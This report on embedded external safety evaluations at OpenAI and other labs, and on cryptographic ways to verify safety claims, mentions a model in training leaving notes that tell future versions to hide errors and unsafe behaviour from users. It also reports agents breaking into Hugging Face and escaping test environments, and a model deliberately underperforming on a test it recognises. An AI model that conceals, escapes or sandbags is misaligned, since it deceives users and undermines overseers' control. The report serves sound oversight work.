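| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, training results, flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Specialists in how models work internally, in a continuing collaboration | What goes wrong inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
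| METR | Two planned assessments, the second still under discussion | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement learning run, and would its monitors catch it? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |

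OpenAI has already encountered something like the behaviour Apollo is asking about. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester with access only to the finished model might never learn of such notes, but Apollo can query checkpoints and examine what the training rewarded.

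Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether a determined tester can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Access covers only the models, periods and claims that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. If the six evaluators notice something odd in another model, they may need OpenAI's permission to investigate it.

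METR will have a narrower scope but more freedom within it. It will study a single training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and it can decide what to look for and change course as it goes. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, when METR wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. The run is OpenAI's largest and probably the one outsiders would have chosen, which eases the concern that OpenAI picked a run it knew to be clean. Because METR can set its own priorities, it can also find things that nobody thought to put in the contract.

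Goodfire looks least like an inspector. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the company down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. Still, a firm that helps to repair a model is poorly placed to certify it, because it would be judging its own work. IATA's auditors may not audit an airline they have recently advised for the same reason.

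Apollo has a milder version of this problem. It has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may have to judge models its earlier research helped shape.

### Whom the evaluators may talk to

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

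A junior engineer whose team ignored a monitor's alerts to meet a deadline might not be on the list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If she goes to Apollo anyway, her employer will find out, so she has good reason to keep quiet. An approved colleague may not know about the alerts. Transocean's survey revealed fear of reprisals on the Deepwater Horizon, but it would have been of little use if managers had chosen who could answer it.

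Apollo may publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer mentions the ignored alerts, Apollo can look for them in the monitoring records and, if it finds them, publish that, subject to redaction. If the records are outside the agreed period, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

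A rule like this has a sensible purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But journalists and accident investigators handle the same problem by looking for a second witness and printing the company's denial. Attestation leaves more of the decision to the company under inspection. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore essential, but it will deter OpenAI from refusing only if people read that part of the report.

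### What the public will learn

Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models, and whether anyone could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, which it calls "meta-transparency". The evaluators in METR and Redwood's summer pilot had no such right.

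Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in more detail. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

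Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a second, more damaging restriction bars it from publishing any results about such models, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access or redactions go to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The board will therefore hear what the public doesn't. This is an improvement on Philadelphia Electric, whose board learned from a letter how badly the Peach Bottom plant was run, after the regulator had shut it. But Transluce will have to trust the committee to act, and rival developers won't learn from this arrangement whether OpenAI's internal models are safe.

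OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods (which clean teams also have), and responsible disclosure, which allows time to fix flaws before publication. Such rules can protect OpenAI without preventing an evaluator from reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

The embedded assessments had not produced public findings by early December. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January, and it intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. That assessment would include how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo's four months would end in mid-March at the earliest, counting from the day of the announcement.

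### Did OpenAI give employee-like access?

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

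Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which mattered most for judging its safety claims. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time.

Raila's point is fair about the industry as a whole, but less so about OpenAI, which could have adopted more of the Evaluator Forum's terms. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and it also has a standard, AEF-1, for the terms on which evaluators work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

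Of the Forum's five conditions, OpenAI does best on admitting several organisations and worst on the access it gives them. The evaluators' independence varies. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and a place to work but no payment, while Goodfire's role is much closer to a supplier's. The redaction rules go further than the Forum would allow. Evaluators have only partial protection from retaliation, since taking no fee removes the threat of losing payment but not of losing access.

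Some restrictions deserve less suspicion than others. Keeping code on the company's own devices protects trade secrets well and barely hinders the inspector. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company with valuable secrets would. But it could use the same power to reject a known critic.

Slack is a harder case because it will contain product plans, salary disputes and private remarks unrelated to safety, as well as messages in which someone first noticed a problem and a colleague told her not to worry. OpenAI could let evaluators search for messages about an agreed list of incidents, and ask a neutral lawyer to review any messages it wanted to withhold.

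The restrictions on interviews are the hardest to justify as trade secret protection. Apollo's evaluators already see training data and query unreleased checkpoints, which a competitor would value far more than most conversations with an engineer. A confidentiality agreement can cover those conversations too. The list of approved employees mainly protects OpenAI's control over how it is portrayed.

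The company has legal reasons to want that control. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Anything an evaluator publishes could help the state's case. INPO's members try to keep its documents out of court for a similar reason. Developers will probably keep restricting what evaluators can write while such lawsuits continue, unless legislators protect candid safety reports as aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

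Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as something nobody forced OpenAI to do, whereas ITPro thinks political pressure forced the company's hand.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Under Amodei's September pledge, Anthropic would have no editorial control over what evaluators publish, which gives them more freedom than OpenAI's agreements do. For its own programme, Anthropic has an arrangement with the large consulting firm Accenture and plans pilots with non-profits.

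A firm of Accenture's size can supply many people who know how to check a company's controls, which three researchers with six days could not do. But Accenture also does business with Anthropic, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help large businesses adopt Claude. The Evaluator Forum's conditions would exclude an evaluator with significant other business with the lab, so the non-profit pilots will be a better test of Amodei's promise.

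A leader at each of Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI has voiced support for embedded evaluators, which is much easier than negotiating terms with them. Google and Meta have done something more concrete by taking part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in an assessment that METR ran early in the year.

### One evaluator with several rivals' secrets

By autumn 2025, METR was planning to assess the risk at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry (METR, 2025). It published the first, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. The report covers 16 February to 16 March and examines the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, in particular the risk that they might begin to operate outside their developer's control.

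Four competitors thus gave information to the same evaluator. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is encouraging evidence that rivals will confide in a common outsider, but it is limited because all four had agreed to join the pilot, which took place before the summer's incidents gave them more to hide.

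An evaluator that works inside several companies knows things that none of them knows. Suppose it finds that company A investigates every serious alert within an hour, while company B leaves weekend alerts until Monday. It can tell B that its response is too slow, but it needs A's permission to explain how A responds faster, and B may reply that nobody could. In a report on the whole industry, the evaluator could write that the fastest developer investigates within an hour. B would then know that a faster response was possible, but if there were only four companies, B might also guess which one the report meant.

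This recovers some of what clean teams lose. An evaluator who has worked at several companies has a sense of good practice, as INPO's borrowed engineers do, and it will improve the questions she asks at the next one. But her questions can reveal other companies' practices. If she asks B why it doesn't keep a particular kind of record, B can infer that another company does.

Reuters found that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to their rivals, according to The Straits Times. An evaluation organisation could reassure the companies by sending a separate team to each one and forbidding the teams to share files. That would be difficult for a small organisation, and nobody could compare the companies if the separation were complete. A reasonable compromise would let the teams share conclusions, such as whether each company met a standard, but not the evidence.

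Such conclusions could help Anthropic keep its promise to match competitors' safeguards, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce doesn't provide for sharing them with rivals.

### When a shared contractor gets it wrong

When several developers rely on the same outside contractor, one mistake by the contractor can affect all of them. For example, a faulty setting in the contractor's test environments can let agents escape at every company that uses them. Irregular, the security company formerly known as Pattern Labs, was involved in test incidents at several developers in 2026. This doesn't show that Irregular was to blame, since a developer also decides what its agents can reach.

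Hiring more evaluators only partly solves the problem. OpenAI has four, but they mostly study different questions, so Apollo is unlikely to notice if Transluce misjudges OpenAI's alignment tests.

An outside evaluator that works for several developers can see before anyone else that they share a problem. If it discovers at OpenAI that a test environment is leaking, and Anthropic uses the same one, it should warn Anthropic that day. A strict confidentiality agreement could forbid the warning, or at least delay it while the evaluator consults its lawyers. Developers could agree in advance to let evaluators immediately warn every client about a dangerous fault in a shared tool, provided they don't name the company where they found the fault or describe the model involved.

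## Can a safety claim be checked without showing the secret?

Human evaluators remember what they see inside a lab, but for some questions a computer can do the checking without any outsider seeing the secret. Cryptographers have developed commitments, which fix a file so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Chip makers sell processors with secure enclaves, which can run one company's secret test on another company's secret model.

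### Fixing a file with a hash

A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. One common type is 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-page memo or a huge model. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same code. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

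Publishing a hash commits a lab to a file it hasn't shown anyone. Suppose a lab writes an incident report in March, publishes the report's hash that month, and lets rivals read the report a year later. The rivals can calculate the hash themselves, and if it matches the published one, the lab hasn't edited the report since March.

A bare hash can give away a short secret. If a lab commits to a test score between 0 and 100, a rival can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the score before hashing it, and to reveal both together.

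A hash can't show that the original report was true. It also changes when a model's weights are compressed to save memory, even if the model behaves almost identically. Customers may welcome this sensitivity. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts AI models, warns that a provider could switch to a compressed version without telling customers, and sells a tool meant to guarantee that they get one specific, unaltered set of weights.

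### Running a secret test on a secret model

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API has to send it her questions, and the developer could train its next model on them. She could avoid this by running the model herself, but few developers would give her the weights. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use one:

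1. The two sides agree on the test and on what result may come out. If they need to write code that works together, they can exchange fake versions of the model and the questions.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash. The processor signs these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
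4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, most of which it can build for itself from public source code. It also looks for a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The code runs only when both sides have approved it.
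6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the encryption keys.

Either side can also redact parts of its code. The enclave then lets the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The first trial used no real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on the code and approving it. The researcher could see the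 model's architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

Google DeepMind went further in a trial that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial used a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

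The reports on both trials put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5 per cent, but they take that figure from earlier research. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smallest models, and the trial used machines with a single graphics processor, while the largest models run on many at once. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model and that researchers still had to address this.

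Enclaves also don't remove the need for trust. Trask and colleagues argue in a 2026 report that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's protections. But in the Gemini trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the manufacturer. Rival labs would want a cloud provider that neither of them owned and that had no stake in either. That rules out some obvious candidates, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Security flaws are also a risk, as researchers have found several ways to attack older enclaves.

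Developers have their own reasons to improve the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar tools as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data.

### Proving a result without showing the data

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

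Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models also rely on random checks that a cheating developer would almost certainly fail. The developer commits to the weights and turns each step of the model's calculation into equations. The proof lets anyone check those equations at random points without learning the weights.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system called ZkAudit, which can prove that a model was trained on a committed dataset and that a published figure came from that model and dataset. The models were small, and included a film recommender and MobileNet v2, an image classifier whose standard version has about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, but anyone could check the proof in about a hundredth of a second.

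Auditing whether the film recommender was suppressing a particular title cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a precise one. Checking 1,020 training images against a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of the proofs for complete training runs. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect data tampering that happened before the developer committed to the data.

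Other researchers have since worked on language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but shows the checker some of the weights.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) through a 32-billion-parameter model. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about six cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model normally. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

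Anthropic's FlashProve, published in November 2026, hides the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes the company's earlier public commitment to build a prototype that could tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one processor, in passages of 1,024 tokens.

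The size of frontier models may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle, though their developers rarely publish it. Length is a bigger problem, because a frontier model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and use software tools before it answers, while Sable's longest reported proof covers 16,384 tokens. Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but its timings are for a 512-token challenge, and developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

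Labs may want to use both techniques. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties don't want to trust hardware, and enclaves where they are willing to.

### An example with a biological-risk test

Suppose lab A wants to know that lab B ran an agreed biological-risk test on the model it sells, and that the model scored below a danger threshold. An independent evaluator has written 500 secret multiple-choice questions for the test, and the labs have agreed to set the threshold at 200 correct answers.

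Before the test, B publishes a hash of its model. The evaluator publishes a hash of her questions, which stops her from making them harder once she knows whose model she is testing.

If they use an enclave, its software checks the model and questions against the published hashes, runs the test and reports only whether the score was below 200. A can check for itself which software ran but doesn't learn the exact score, and B doesn't learn the questions.

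If they use a zero-knowledge proof, B runs the test on its own computers. A doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, and in principle the proof can hide the questions and the exact score from A. But B has to see the questions to run them. Because B has already committed to the model, it can't use them to improve this result, though the evaluator will need new questions for B's next model. At FlashProve's reported speed, 500 questions that each filled a 1,024-token passage would take about 77 minutes on one processor.

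| What A wants to know | Hash alone | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the model B committed to? | Yes, but someone must have the file | Yes | Yes |
| Did it score below the threshold? | No | Yes, if the enclave is secure | Yes |
| Do B's customers get the same model? | No | Only if B also serves them from an enclave | Only if B also proves the answers they receive |
| Did the test bring out the model's full ability? | No | No | No |
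| Does B use a more dangerous model internally? | No | No | No |

B could test one model and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing enclave results in a public registry so that users can verify they are using the audited model. Its prototype used Llama-3.1. A could also demand proofs for a random selection of B's answers to customers. If another model had written 1 per cent of the answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

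For their proofs, Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from one run to the next. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original about 86 per cent of the time, and FlashProve's about 91 to 93 per cent. Either B would have to sell the whole-number version, or A would have to accept a test of a close copy of the model B sells.

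A score of 150 may only mean that B ran a weak test. Its staff may have given the model no tools or too little time to reason, or tested it with the safety training that makes it refuse still in place. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers can't currently verify a provider's hidden instructions or how much reasoning it allows. The labs could write these settings into the agreed code, and the enclave would then show that B had used them. But someone who knows how to get the best performance from such a model would still have to choose the settings.

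A model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, and then the proof would be valid but the result misleading. Sealing the test makes this harder to notice, because noticing it requires someone to read the answers, as OpenAI's staff did to catch their grader's mistakes. The labs could let the evaluator read B's answers, but she would then learn more about the model.

Internal use of models is the hardest to check. B can prove that it ran a particular model, but to prove that it ran no others, it would have to account for every computer it controls. A perfect proof about the public version of ChatGPT would not have revealed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

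### What inspectors would still have to ask people

Much of a peer review covers things a computer can't calculate. The developer in the invented two-week visit could have proved that its emergency plan hadn't changed for a year while its staff were still confused about who could stop the agent.

Staffing is similarly hard to check. A lab could prove that three people were on duty every weekend, but not that they understood the alerts or had time to read them. An inspector can find that out by sitting with them for an afternoon.

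Commitments would help more with the handling of warnings. If a lab published a hash of its alert log every night, it couldn't later delete an alert from Saturday or pretend someone had answered it before Monday. Inspectors could rely on the log when picking alerts to investigate. But the log contains only the warnings somebody recorded. An engineer who is afraid of her manager may say nothing, and an inspector is more likely to learn of her fear by asking, as the reviewers did on the Deepwater Horizon.
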